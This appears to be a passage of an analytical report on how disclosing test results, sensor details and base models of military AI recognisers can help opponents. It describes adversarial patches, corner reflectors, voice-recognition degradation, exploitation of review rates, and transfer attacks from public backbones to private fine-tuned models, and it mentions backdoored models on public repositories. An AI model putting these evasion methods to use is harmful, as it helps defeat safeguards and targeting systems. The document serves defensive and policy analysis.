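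The less-informed attacker had the same training pictures as the owner, so the comparison shows what knowing the weights and the defence adds for an opponent who already has the data. A patch computed on YOLOv3 was also tested against a smaller detector with a different design. It lowered the ordinary version's confidence from 0.66 to 0.55 and didn't lower the ARMOR version's.

Wang and colleagues also printed the less-informed attacker's patch and stuck it on a car roof. Confidence fell to 0.01 for the undefended starting version and 0.38 for the ordinary detector, but was still 0.75 for ARMOR. This seems to differ from RAND's outdoor result because the sensors were in different positions. A camera overlooking a side street can capture a pattern on a roof that a drone at 400 feet can't.

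*Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note by Yu and Chopra from the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, describes a test using smartphone photographs of 1:35 plastic models of the Bradley fighting vehicle and a mortar carrier. Changing the vehicles' appearance made a neural network less accurate, which suggests that it relied on details an enemy could alter. Those details might not be visible from an aircraft, however, so tests on small models provide little evidence about battlefield distances.

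Announcing a defence can also reveal a weakness other than the one it fixes. Wang and colleagues drove palm-sized toy cars past the camera to imitate motion blur. With no patch, ARMOR's confidence was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary detector. If the same were true of full-size vehicles, an opponent who learned that a drone used this defence might drive faster.

### Reflectors and altered voices

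Imaging radar builds a picture from echoes, so an opponent who wants to change the picture has to change the echoes. Zhang and colleagues studied a cheap way to do this with corner reflectors, metal shapes with three faces that send a radar pulse back towards its source. The strength of the echo is proportional to

a⁴ / λ²

where a is the reflector's size and λ is the radar's wavelength. By their estimate, a reflector one foot wide can produce an echo equivalent to a 500-square-metre target, which is enough to obscure things near it.

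They tested the idea only by computer. They trained a model to find and identify ten kinds of vehicle in scenes made by pasting MSTAR vehicles onto larger radar backgrounds. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a model for both finding a vehicle and naming it correctly. The results were:

| Test scene | Mean average precision (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57 |
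| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32 |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57 |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56 |

The reflector greatly degraded the model's performance, and using it required no knowledge of the model. Retraining the model on pictures with reflectors almost eliminated the effect, so the echoes must still have contained enough information to identify the vehicles, which the original model had failed to use. D in the earlier formula was therefore still high. If a larger reflector, or several together, obscured the scene completely, as Zhang and colleagues expect they could, retraining would not help.

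The opponent therefore wants a reflector on the far side of that line. To choose the reflector's size, it needs to know the radar's wavelength and resolution. It can learn the wavelength fairly easily once the radar has been transmitting within range of its receivers. The resolution and the usual angle of view are harder to learn that way, so publishing them would probably help the opponent more. The successful retraining is also limited evidence, because it dealt with only one reflector in one position.

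Zhang and colleagues found that crude methods also work against software that identifies speakers by voice. The system they tested correctly identified the speaker 82 per cent of the time on clips from 100 Mandarin speakers. An adversarial attack that adds static too faint to hear lowered this to 70 per cent. Ordinary static lowered it to 56 per cent, and reducing the sampling rate, the number of measurements per second in the recording, lowered it to 32 per cent. Cutting the sampling rate by only 10 per cent had a large effect, and people couldn't hear the difference.

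The comparison is a little unfair to the adversarial attack, since the researchers had computed it against a different system that transcribes speech. But the attack also failed in practice, because background noise ruined the effect when they played an altered clip into a microphone and sent it by radio. The cruder changes require no access to the model's weights. An opponent would gain more from learning that the owner had trained the system at a single sampling rate, a fact that might look harmless in a technical description. The owner could remove that weakness by training at many rates.

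### Combining sensors

The cases so far involve an owner who relies on one sensor at a time. A printed patch won't fool a radar or a radio receiver, and Zhang and colleagues think that combining sensors would probably defeat current adversarial attacks, which work on only one kind of sensor. The rule for combining the sensors determines how much protection this gives and how much it matters if the opponent learns about one of them.

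Suppose that a system has three sensors, each of which detects a vehicle 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Suppose also that an opponent who knows enough about a sensor can stop it from detecting anything. The chance of detecting the vehicle is then:

| Sensors defeated | Any one is enough (per cent) | Two must agree (per cent) | All three must agree (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
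| None | 99.9 | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| One | 99.0 | 81.0 | 0 |
| Two | 90.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two sensors must agree, the owner loses about 16 percentage points by disclosing one sensor's weakness and another 81 by disclosing the other's. A ministry that reviewed each release separately might approve both. Among its five attackers, RAND found a similar but much smaller effect for disclosing the architecture and the training data.

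If detection by any one of the three sensors is enough, the owner can reveal a good deal about the first two and still detect most vehicles, but the system will raise more false alarms. If each sensor has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the system would raise a false alarm 14.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent when two must agree. An opponent could also set off an alarm by fooling a single sensor with a decoy. The rule for combining the sensors is therefore valuable information in itself, because an opponent can use it to work out how many sensors to attack and whether hiding or decoys will work better.

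This example optimistically assumes that sensors fail independently. In the Uber crash in Arizona, the car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The camera didn't detect the pedestrian until two seconds before the impact, although investigators considered the road adequately lit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, and that a case unusual for one sensor can be unusual for another. With two of the three wrong, a majority vote would have failed too. An opponent may be able to cause such joint failures on purpose, for example by parking under a bridge.

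One recommended defense is a system that records every object it detects and matches new detections to old ones, even when the label changes. An adversary who briefly defeated one sensor would then gain less, because the system would still have a record that something was there.

Combining sensors can also leave an opponent who knows about only some of them worse off than if it had done nothing. Corner reflectors show up on radar as bright spots, which analysts know are probably man-made. An army that knows about the radar but not the camera may use reflectors to confuse a radar model and attract an aircraft with a camera instead. The system's owner can't count on this, since a careful opponent will assume that other sensors exist.

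Knowing the order in which a system uses its sensors also helps an opponent. Many people could guess that a surveillance drone carries both a radar and a camera, so a state loses little by disclosing that. If the state adds that the camera is pointed only where the radar has already detected something, the opponent learns that hiding from the radar is enough.

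## What test results and failure records reveal

An opponent with a recogniser's test results can look up the conditions in which the system fails and wait for them, and so may not need to attack the software. This approach requires no surrogate model, printed patch or jammer, and the owner has little chance of noticing it.

### An average and its parts

Suppose that a state tests a vehicle detector and finds that it detects 95 per cent of vehicles in clear air but only 40 per cent in dust. In the region where the detector will serve, the air is dusty 10 per cent of the time. The average detection rate is therefore

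0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5 per cent

An opponent who moves without regard to the weather faces this average detection rate and has a 10.5 per cent chance of getting past undetected. One who knows how the rate varies with the weather can move only in dust, when the rate is 40 per cent, and has a 60 per cent chance. The advantage grows with repeated trips. If the trips are independent, the chance of making three undetected rises from about 1 in 860 to better than 1 in 5.

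The average alone would not have told the opponent to wait for dust. Call the average A, the share of dusty weather p and the detection rate in dust d, all as fractions. The detector can't find more than all of the vehicles in clear air, so

d ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/p

Here the right-hand side is slightly below zero, so a detector with an average of 89.5 per cent could find anything from none to all of the vehicles in dust. Only very high averages are informative. An average of 99 per cent would mean that the detector finds at least 90 per cent of vehicles in dust, which the owner might be happy for an opponent to know.

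A breakdown of test results by condition helps an opponent only as far as it improves on what they would have done without it. Anyone can guess that dust is bad for a camera, and an opponent who acted on that guess would do just as well as one who had read the results. But few people would guess that a detector fails on wet roads or when the sun is low. Even a correct guess doesn't tell a commander whether the advantage is large enough to justify waiting for those conditions, which could take days.

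The figures are also only as reliable as the trials behind them. If the system detected the vehicle in 8 of 20 test runs in dust, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 64 per cent. An opponent who reads "40 per cent" without the number of runs may risk a convoy on very little evidence.

An average is thus fairly safe to publish, but it can mislead the people it is supposed to inform. The figure holds only if the opponent's vehicles move regardless of the weather. If they start moving only in dust, the detector will find 40 per cent of them, not the 89.5 per cent that an ally may have planned around.

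### Thresholds, reviewers and failure logs

A detector's confidence scores can also help an opponent. Suppose trucks typically score 0.9 in clear air and 0.55 in dust. The detector will usually report a truck in dust if its reporting threshold is 0.5, and usually won't if the threshold is 0.6. An opponent who knows the scores but not the threshold can't tell whether dust alone will hide the trucks or whether they need netting as well. The owner can change the threshold overnight, so an old threshold is much less useful to an opponent than an old table of scores.

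Some owners may send only low-confidence detections to a human reviewer. A record of high-confidence mistakes would then be especially useful to an opponent, because nobody would check those detections. The National Academies committee points out that models can't reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data, so such mistakes are likely in unfamiliar conditions.

Review rates can be exploited with simple arithmetic. Suppose that reviewers can check 200 detections a day and the detector normally produces 150. An opponent who knows both numbers sets out enough decoys to produce another 325. If the reviewers pick at random, the chance that the detector finds a given truck in clear air and a reviewer looks at it is

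0.95 × 200/475 = 40 per cent

The decoys have helped the opponent as much as dust would, but they are easier to notice. An owner who sees the number of detections triple may call in more reviewers.

Records of how people use a system can also be sensitive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes DARPA trials in which expert test pilots monitored software as it flew in simulated air combat. The pilots could override the software and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. An opponent that knew which manoeuvres made pilots take over could try to provoke those manoeuvres.

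A log of individual failures is harder for an adversary to exploit than a table of rates. One entry about a truck that the detector missed beside a barn at dusk may reflect only bad luck, but ten similar entries suggest a pattern. An engineer's note that the detector confuses trucks with long shadows is even more useful to an adversary, and it is also what the owner's staff most need to fix the fault.

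Thorough testing produces a lot of this material. At a 2022 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), Jane Pinelis of the Pentagon's AI office described how the office tests models. Testers count a model's errors on held-back data, measure how much new data differ from its training data, look for natural changes that make it fail, and then attack it. She said the office made tools available to industry but didn't share the test data, and that it preferred not to advertise some of the tools. It was also setting up an incident database.

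The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a central store of test results for particular missions and regions, including measures of degraded performance and susceptibility to manipulation. This would help officials compare products before buying them, but it would also let a thief take the results from one place instead of breaking into many separate programmes.

### What the Pentagon's test office publishes

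The US Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to check that weapons work in combat conditions before mass production. American troops in Vietnam had received inadequately tested M16 rifles that failed in battle. The office's remit includes military AI. Under a 2023 directive, it evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have been rigorously tested, including against what an adversary might do.

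The law requires DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, to send Congress an unclassified version of its annual report with no restrictions on circulation. The Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, cites a second law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reviews individual programmes, including the F-35 fighter, the Sentinel A4 radar and the Ford-class aircraft carrier. The most sensitive findings remain classified.

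For its 2021 report, the office added a version for Congress and Defense Department staff marked "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that isn't secret but that the government restricts. The public version left out performance data on more than 20 programmes, Breaking Defense (2022) reported. POGO obtained the restricted version and released it, so outsiders could see what had been withheld. Breaking Defense found little in the F-35 section that would surprise people who followed the aircraft closely. According to Inside Defense, the restricted version put the fleet's average availability at 61 per cent. That figure could help an enemy estimate how many aircraft it will face, but it wouldn't help the enemy hide from them. The office went back to a single public report in January 2023, after criticism from lawmakers and the press.

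On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop functions that the law didn't require, according to GAO (2026), Congress's auditor. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 by GAO's count, or from 251 to 152 by POGO's.

On 30 July 2026, the office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public access. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) says readers now need a military access card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check. Officials had already blocked publication of GAO's yearly report on the F-35.

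The Pentagon's explanation is that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". There is something to this. In the dust example, neither the average nor the clear-air rate gives away the rate in dust. But an opponent who finds those two figures in different documents, and looks up how often the air is dusty, can work out the third:

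(89.5 − 0.9 × 95) ÷ 0.1 = 40 per cent

Rounding gives the owner some protection. If the documents give the two figures rounded to 90 and 95, the rate in dust could be from about 35 to 55 per cent, but even 55 per cent would be low enough to make most commanders wait for dust.

The argument is much weaker as a reason to withdraw old reports. There is only one report a year, so a rival's analysts could have read all 25 without AI. They could also have saved copies, and POGO found on 17 August that the files were still on the Defense Department's website for anyone who knew the addresses. POGO has since made copies available itself. AI may well make it easier to combine the reports with thousands of other documents, but taking down files that rivals could already have does little to prevent that. The argument is better suited to future reports. A Pentagon official did not clarify whether those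 would be restricted too when Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* raised the question.

### Hiding poor performance

Critics suspect another motive. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in a letter of 12 August that the removal looked like an attempt to avoid disclosing information the public needs to judge expensive weapons (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They asked for the reports to be restored and for answers by 26 August. On 31 August, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) still described the collection as closed to anyone without a card.

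The suspicion has some history. Congress gave the test office responsibility for live-fire trials in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley fighting vehicle. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that bad test results anger a weapon's backers because publicity can interrupt its funding. But a state with excellent weapons also has reason to hide their few flaws, so the secrecy does not prove that American weapons are bad, though Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center called it "proof positive" that they are.

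The kind of information a government withholds is better evidence of its motives. Hiding how often a detector fails in dust hinders an enemy, while hiding that the detector is three years late mainly protects the people in charge of it. The Pentagon withdrew whole reports, so outsiders can't tell which kind of information it was concerned about. Wheeler complains that the reports had already lost most of their useful detail in recent years. If he is right, the public has lost less than it seems, but the reports were also less dangerous than the Pentagon claims.

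The staff cuts may do more damage than the removal. GAO warned that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". A military that conceals a bad test result can still repair the fault or warn its crews. It can't do either if it never ran the test, and the enemy may discover the fault first.

### Two failed trials

Journalists and authors have also publicized individual trials that went wrong. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports 2021 remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force about an experimental target-recognition program that had worked well in perfect conditions. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that the program's training data showed a single missile from an oblique angle, and that testers then asked it to find several missiles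 from almost directly overhead. It was right only about 25 per cent of the time. Simpson said it was "confidently wrong", and Military Times describes the 90 per cent in Defense One's headline as the program's confidence in its own answers.

An opponent gained very little from Simpson's account, because he was describing an experiment and there was no system in service to exploit. The testers had changed both the number of missiles and the angle, and the published accounts don't separate the two effects. This limits their use to a missile crew, which can park its launchers close together but can't choose where an aircraft flies. The general lesson that recognisers may fail at unfamiliar angles was useful mainly to officers who might otherwise have trusted a confidence score of 90 per cent.

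Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the other, better-known trial in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers in a DARPA programme spent several days teaching a detector to recognise Marines as they walked around, then challenged the Marines to reach it undetected. All of them succeeded. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

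This account is more useful to an opponent because it describes methods that anyone can copy for free. But soldiers already know to hide, and the methods worked against a prototype that had been trained for a few days. Its developers could add images of somersaulting Marines to the training data. To plan an operation, an opponent would want the failure rate of a named system in service, under conditions the opponent can create or wait for, and neither account includes one.

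### When protection gives the weakness away

An owner who publishes nothing may still reveal a weakness by protecting it. The political scientist Robert Powell studied this problem in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), with terrorist attacks in mind. In his model, a defender must divide its resources among several sites before an attacker chooses where to strike, and only the defender knows how vulnerable the sites are. Spending more on a weak site reduces the loss if it is attacked, but an attacker who sees the spending may conclude that the site is weak and become more likely to strike it.

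An invented example shows how protection can backfire. Two valleys lead to a border, and a detector watches each of them. The opponent knows that the northern detector misses 30 per cent of vehicles. The southern one misses 10 per cent if it copes with dust and 60 per cent if it doesn't, and the opponent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it doesn't. It therefore expects the southern detector to miss

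0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25 per cent

and sends its vehicles north, where 30 per cent get through.

The owner knows that the southern detector works poorly in dust. The owner has spare patrols that would reduce the share of vehicles getting through the southern valley from 60 to 40 per cent. If it sends them openly and the opponent guesses why, the opponent will switch from the north, where 30 per cent of its vehicles get through, to the southern valley, where 40 per cent will, and the border as a whole will be less secure. If the patrols could reduce the southern share to 20 per cent, the opponent would stay in the north, and the owner could send them without worrying about what they revealed.

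Powell finds that secrecy generally matters more when extra spending does no more good at weak sites than at strong ones. The defender then spends as it would if the weak sites were strong, so an attacker learns nothing from watching. When extra spending does more good at weak sites, protecting them may be worth the risk of exposing them. In the example, an owner whose southern detector worked might also send patrols as a bluff. If owners sent patrols whether or not the detector worked, the opponent would learn nothing from them.

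In a related model from *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007), the defender sometimes prefers to leave a site more vulnerable even when it could reduce the danger for free. This can make sense because protecting one site may lead the attacker to choose another where the damage would be worse.

The owner of a military recogniser might order radars that see through dust, or run a series of flights to photograph vehicles in a desert soon after a trial. An opponent that reads procurement notices could infer from this spending that the recogniser does poorly in those conditions, without seeing any test results. The owner can make this inference harder by buying the radar for several types of drone at once, including some that don't need it, but that is expensive.

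Powell's reasoning also applies to selective publication. If a ministry publishes a detector's results in clear air, rain and snow but leaves out dust, readers will suspect that the detector did badly in dust. Likewise, once the ministry announces that its best detector works in dust, readers will start to take its silence about the others as an admission that they don't. The public version of the 2021 Pentagon report had this defect, since anyone could see which programmes' data had been removed, although the leaked section on the F-35 suggests that a missing entry didn't always hide much.

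A ministry can avoid giving such hints by deciding what to publish before it sees the results and applying the same rule to every system, good or bad. For example, it might always release the average and never the breakdown. By this standard, the Pentagon's withdrawal of every report in 2026 was better secrecy than its selective cuts in 2022, because it treated all programmes alike. But Powell's model includes only a defender and an attacker, so it leaves out the allied convoy that needs to know about the dust and the outside critics who might get the detector repaired.

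## What opponents already know and how quickly a weakness can be repaired

A disclosure does harm only to the extent that it adds to what the opponent would have known anyway. If the opponent would have found a weakness next week, publishing it today costs the owner a week of extra losses. If the owner repairs it tomorrow, it costs a day. The added harm is roughly

H = (s₁ − s₀) × n

Here s₁ is the opponent's chance of success in one engagement if it has the disclosed information, and s₀ is its chance if it doesn't. The variable n is the number of engagements until the owner repairs the weakness or the opponent would have found it on its own, whichever comes first.

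Suppose a disclosure raises a truck's chance of passing a detector unseen from 10 to 40 per cent, and the opponent sends five trucks a day. If the owner needs 20 days to repair the weakness, the opponent sends 100 trucks in that time, and 30 more get through than would have without the disclosure. If the opponent would have found the weakness after four days anyway, the disclosure makes a difference only for the first 20 trucks, and 6 more get through because of it.

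The expression can overstate the harm. If an owner starts repairing a weakness only after the opponent begins to exploit it, early disclosure brings forward losses that would have happened anyway. Over a long war, the total might barely change. In a short war, the fighting could end before the opponent would have found the weakness on its own, in which case the disclosure causes the full amount of harm.

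### Captured drones and other sources

An opponent has several ways to learn about a system whose owner discloses nothing:

| Source | What the opponent can learn | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Captured hardware | Sensors, computer, any software and data on board | Training pictures, trial results, anything kept on the ground |
| Procurement papers | Suppliers, types of sensor, sometimes the base model | Settings, thresholds, the finished model |
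| Published research | Methods that a country's engineers have mastered | Which methods its armed forces use |
| Repeated encounters | Which tactics seem to work | Why they work |

Research papers and procurement notices mostly help opponents narrow down their guesses. An American analyst can learn from the Chinese radar dataset ATRNet-STAR which 40 types of vehicle the researchers imaged, but not whether any Chinese aircraft carries a model trained on those images. Opponents can also learn from repeated encounters with a system, though this can take a while, as it did with the Excalibur shell. Capturing a system can be much quicker, and Ukrainian investigators' examinations of two Russian drones are examples of what can be learned this way.

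The V2U is a Russian attack drone that searches for and selects targets by itself. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence published details of its construction in June 2025, about four months after the drone entered combat. Investigators found a Chinese minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin module. UNITED24 Media also lists a Sony light sensor, Chinese motors and the names of several suppliers.

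They were much less sure how the drone finds its way. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine's Sumy Oblast* quotes them as saying that the Russians have "likely" given up on satellite navigation, since the drone has only one GPS module, and that it "likely" compares camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Accounts of its radio equipment conflict. UNITED24 Media describes manual control through a Ukrainian SIM card, whereas *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. Russia may have built more than one version, in which case a wreck would be reliable evidence only about the batch it came from.

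The other drone is the Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft that Russia reportedly began test-flying with AI guidance in May 2026. On 6 July a Molniya hit an apartment building near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, reports that others in the same attack failed to explode and that their computers were unencrypted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators could examine both the terrain images used for navigation and the code specifying which kinds of object to attack. The software had been trained to recognise propane tanks, among other things.

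A drone that recognises targets without a radio link must carry its model's weights. Anyone who can read its computer can probably copy them, although Tom's Hardware mentions only the images and the target list. Engineers with a copy could test it themselves and would have little need for Russia's test results. For an expendable drone like this one, the onboard model may stay secret only until an opponent recovers a drone that failed to explode. Encryption would give the owner more time. A surveillance drone that sends its pictures to a computer at home would reveal even less if captured, because it doesn't carry the model.

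### Public models in military use

An opponent doesn't need to capture anything if the system's owner built it on a model that anyone can download. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements to run AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle on classified military networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which names the companies, also reports that more than 1.3 million of the department's personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

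The developers of Gemini and ChatGPT keep the models' weights private, so outsiders can query the civilian versions but can't calculate gradients from them. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights. Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Reflection is also working on open models but had not released one when the deals were signed.

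The evidence on China is thinner. Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), a commentary in favour of American open-weight models, claims that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies support Chinese military work, including target recognition and war-gaming. Baptista (2026) reports for Reuters, in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, that Chinese researchers have used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help train defence systems. Using the models this way doesn't require their weights, and it doesn't give an attacker a copy of the Chinese systems.

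None of this shows that an army's vehicle recogniser runs on a public model. The American agreements mainly concern large general-purpose models, which staff use for analysis, planning and office work. Liezenga and colleagues remark that military developers increasingly start from pretrained models, which is more relevant to recognisers, but they don't name any system in service.

### Attacking a private model through its public base

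Developers adapt a pretrained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. They may then keep the result private and assume that an attacker can't do much without access to it.

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on speech transcription software. They fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Then they used only the public versions, without querying the private fine-tuned ones, to calculate faint noise that would spoil a transcription. The noise had at most about a 500th of the speech's power.

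The noise raised the private models' average word error rate from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, so a transcript at 92.6 per cent is useless. Attacks still transferred to models fine-tuned on as much as 1,000 hours of speech.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, asked what else an attacker needs to know once it has the public base. They trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones and made about 20,000 comparisons between surrogates and targets. They also tried an attack that uses the backbone alone. It looks for a small change δ to the picture x that will

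maximise 1 − cos(B(x), B(x + δ))

B(x) is the list of numbers the backbone uses to summarise the picture, and the cosine is 1 when two such lists point in the same direction. The attack alters the picture to move its summary as far as it can from the original's. The attacker doesn't need to know the private model's purpose, its labels or how its owner trained it.

On average, the backbone attack worked at least as well as one from a surrogate built with full knowledge of the target's training except the resulting weights. It also worked better than most attacks from surrogates that differed from the target. Those surrogates were much less effective when the owner had retrained the whole network instead of only its last layers, but the backbone attack worked in both cases. So an attacker may do better to use the base model unchanged than to imitate fine-tuning they haven't seen.

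If the same is true of military models, an owner who has already named a model's base gives away little more by describing how it was fine-tuned. However, Arakelyan and colleagues' claim that the backbone attack beats a strong black-box attack is weaker than it seems, because they allowed the black-box attacker only 10 queries per picture, far below NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000.

How much an opponent gains by learning a system's backbone (the pretrained model it is built on) depends on the backbone. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tests attacks on detectors of generated images. Attacks transferred between two public backbones, CLIP and Swin, about 56 per cent of the time. Against detectors built on a third, DINOv2, attacks prepared on other backbones succeeded only 8 to 10 per cent of the time. An owner who used DINOv2 would therefore have good reason to keep that secret, provided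 that the opponent wouldn't think of trying DINOv2 anyway. The number of popular backbones is limited, and an opponent with a few spare computers can prepare attacks on all of them.

Naming the base model of one system may also expose others. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which studies models that interpret brain signals, points out that many private systems can be built from one public model and share its weaknesses. If a ministry names the model behind its translation software, it may also reveal the one behind its interception software.

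The name also helps with sabotage. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, warn that attackers can plant malware or a backdoor in models on public repositories. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on one of these, Hugging Face. As with sources of training data, the danger arises when the owner next downloads from the repository. Smith and Ingram, who work at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, think breaking into the software around a model is often more practical than computing adversarial examples, at least for an attacker who can reach the network.

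The attackers in these transfer experiments altered digital files, and such changes may not work in the field, as with RAND's altered voice clip.

Owners can also defend a fine-tuned model. Nafez and colleagues calculated attacks on the public base and included the altered recordings in the fine-tuning. With two further changes to the training, this cut the error rate under attack from 92.6 to 27.8 per cent. An attacker who knew the method could apply it to a surrogate and calculate attacks on that, and the first version of the defence gave limited protection against this. They improved it by also training on attacks calculated from the public and private models together, which somewhat weakened the protection against simpler attacks. Naming the base is less risky for an owner who has done all this, though an error rate of 27.8 per cent is still high.

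### How long repairs take

In the Second World War, both sides kept finding ways to defeat each other's radars and radios. Zhang and colleagues draw from this the lesson that an armed force must be quick to recognise that the enemy has defeated a device, to withdraw it and to issue a replacement. They apply it to AI with these rough estimates:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | Highly variable |
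| Devising a software patch, countermeasure or new procedure | Days to weeks |
| Installing new software | Hours |
| Training personnel | Weeks |

The figure of hours covers only installation. If the engineers in the truck example need two weeks to devise a patch and a day to install it, between 22 and 23 extra trucks get through before they finish. The estimate also assumes that technicians can reach the system. They can update a drone between flights, but they can't update a missile sealed in its canister until someone opens the canister. Repeating the full trials after each change also takes longer than checking only that the patch works.

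Replacing a sensor takes much longer. The development of drones that can interpret their own camera images gives a rough idea of how long, because it was partly a response to jamming. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, says Russia and Ukraine had both been working on this kind of machine vision since at least mid-2023. The V2U, which apparently navigates by camera, entered combat some 20 months later, in February 2025. In the truck example, a weakness that lasted 20 months would let about 900 extra trucks through.

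This comparison is loose because the early machine-vision drones used their cameras to lock on to targets an operator had chosen, which is a different job from navigating by camera. They were also cheap new aircraft developed during a war, and fitting a new receiver to thousands of existing shells could well take longer.

Countermeasures can appear faster than that. Tom's Hardware reports that by late August 2026, people in Zaporizhzhia had propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. That was less than four months after the Molniya's first AI-guided tests and about seven weeks after the fatal strike. It is unclear whether the sheeting works, and whether the idea came from the captured code or just from seeing what the drones flew at.

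If it does work, Russian developers will need pictures of covered tanks to retrain the model. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says Ukraine's recognition models have the same problem and need continuous updates from the battlefield as the enemy refines its evasion. A repair may therefore last only until the enemy changes its methods again. The Ukrainian cases with known dates involve new drones and physical countermeasures, so they support the view that hardware changes take many months but can't confirm RAND's estimate for software.

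### Keeping spare models

An owner can save time by preparing replacement models in advance. RAND tested such reserve models, which Zhang and colleagues call shelved models. An owner with credible evidence of a theft can switch to one instead of spending days or weeks devising a fix. However, every model is weaker because each is trained on only part of the data.

RAND's figures allow a rough estimate of when that price is worth paying. Under attack, the single model trained on everything was 18 per cent accurate if the attacker lacked its weights and 8 per cent accurate if the attacker had them. If a share q of all attacks would come from such an attacker, its average accuracy under attack is

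18(1 − q) + 8q = 18 − 10q

If the shelved models are 11 per cent accurate, the middle of RAND's range of 10 to 12, and the owner always swaps them in time, they do better only if 18 − 10q is below 11. That requires q to be above 0.7, so more than 70 per cent of attacks would have to come from someone with stolen weights. This fits Zhang and colleagues' advice to use the method only when such attacks are very likely. The calculation leaves out the accuracy that the weaker models lose when nobody is attacking them. All the numbers come from RAND's toy model, so they can't be used to locate the threshold for a real recogniser.

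The defence is weaker still if the spares are built on a public base model. If the owner fine-tunes every spare from the same downloaded model, an attacker can use that model to develop attacks on all of them without stealing one first. Spares built on different base models should fail together less often, especially if one base model is as resistant to transferred attacks as DINOv2 was. But the owner would have to develop and test each spare separately, and a small force may not have the staff to do that.

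### Noticing the attack

Being able to repair a weakness quickly helps only if the owner knows that something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that noticing an attack depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and statistical alerts.

In the truck example, 40 per cent of five trucks a day get past, so the detector misses two a day. Suppose that each appears in one picture, and that staff check one in every 1,000 pictures in which the detector found nothing. The average wait before they come across a missed truck is

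1 ÷ (2 × 0.001) = 500 days

If they check one picture in 100, the wait falls to 50 days. By then they have found only one missed truck, which looks like an ordinary mistake because the detector also missed some trucks before the disclosure. They would need to find several more to conclude that the miss rate had risen. In this example, checking ten times as many pictures saves 450 days, while cutting the time to devise and install a patch from 15 days to one saves 14 days.

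Other evidence can alert an owner sooner. If a detector reports an empty road while trucks are using it to deliver ammunition, the owner will soon learn of the error when the guns they supply open fire. Theft of a model's weights may leave traces on a network, but the owner of a drone that failed to return may never find out whether it burned or an opponent recovered it intact for study.

The objection that owners must notice a weakness before they can repair it applies much more to some disclosures than to others. An owner that publishes a model's weights, or the name of its base model, doesn't know which weakness an opponent will find, so it must wait for signs of an attack. An owner considering releasing a record of failures in snow already knows about the weakness, so its engineers can start retraining the model before anyone outside reads the record. If the fault is in the software,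 they may finish first. If the camera can't see through snow, they can't repair the weakness that quickly, and an opponent may have several winters to exploit it.

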